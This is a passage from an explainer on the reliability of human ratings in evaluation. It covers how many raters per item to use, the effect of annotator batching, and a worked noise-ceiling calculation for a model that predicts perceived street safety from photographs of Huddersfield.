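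The simulation also treated every rating as coming from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. Each rater in the toxicity dataset had labelled a batch of 20 comments. When the resampling kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A severe rater affects all 20 comments in a batch, so the labels contain less information than 20 labels from different people.

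One rater per comment was still best for accuracy on that dataset, but the best number was now 40 for the chatbot conversations, with a budget of 5,000 ratings, and 100 for D3code, with a budget of 10,000. In the earlier study, one or two raters had been best for these datasets. For the chatbot conversations, the switch from simulated to resampled ratings seems to explain the change, rather than rater tracking, because the best number was 40 with or without tracking. The advice on how many raters to use for accuracy therefore depends on details of the simulation.

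Other research is also divided on whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets and found that, for the same budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) checked whether repeated evaluations rank systems in the same order, and found that rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

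### A noise ceiling for street safety

When people rate on an ordinal scale, researchers often measure a model's performance by the correlation between its scores and the average human rating. Even a perfect model cannot reach a correlation of 1, because an average of a few ratings still contains random error. The highest expected correlation, called the *noise ceiling*, is the square root of the reliability of the average.

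*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculated a ceiling on the performance of a system that predicts how safe people feel on a street. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how safe they would feel standing in places shown in photographs of Huddersfield, in northern England. The 494 photographs received 3,669 ratings. Two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

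To estimate reliability, the researchers split each photograph's raters into two random halves and correlated the halves' average ratings, which gave 0.356. Each half has half the ratings, so they applied the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of the full average as 2 × 0.356 / (1 + 0.356) = 0.525. The ceiling is √0.525 = 0.725, although the paper reports 0.737. The system's correlation with the average rating was 0.262, about 36% of the ceiling.

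The ceiling on correlation rises with the number of ratings per photograph. Parkinson and colleagues estimate it at 0.37 for one rating, 0.78 for ten and 0.87 for twenty. A correlation of 0.35 would be close to the ceiling with one rating but far below it with twenty, so a published correlation means little unless the number of ratings is also reported.

A single rating has an estimated reliability of 0.138. If people either recognised a photograph's true category or guessed in the proportions of the true categories, independently of one another, their accuracy would be √0.138, or 0.37. But this calculation counts every difference between people as noise, including differences in how safe they really feel. The 37 participants who identified as women or girls gave lower ratings on average than the others. The reliability figure therefore does not show that most ratings were random.

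The ceiling does not explain the system's weak performance either. Parkinson and colleagues tested a second version, which had scored 44% higher than the first on a benchmark of 49 photographs, but its correlation with the Huddersfield ratings was 0.250, no higher than the first version's. They suggest that a constraint common to both versions, rather than either model, may be limiting performance. Rater noise cannot be that constraint, because both versions are far below the ceiling. The two versions' predictions correlated at only 0.155 with each other, so averaging them, after putting both on the same scale, would raise the correlation with the ratings to about 0.34.
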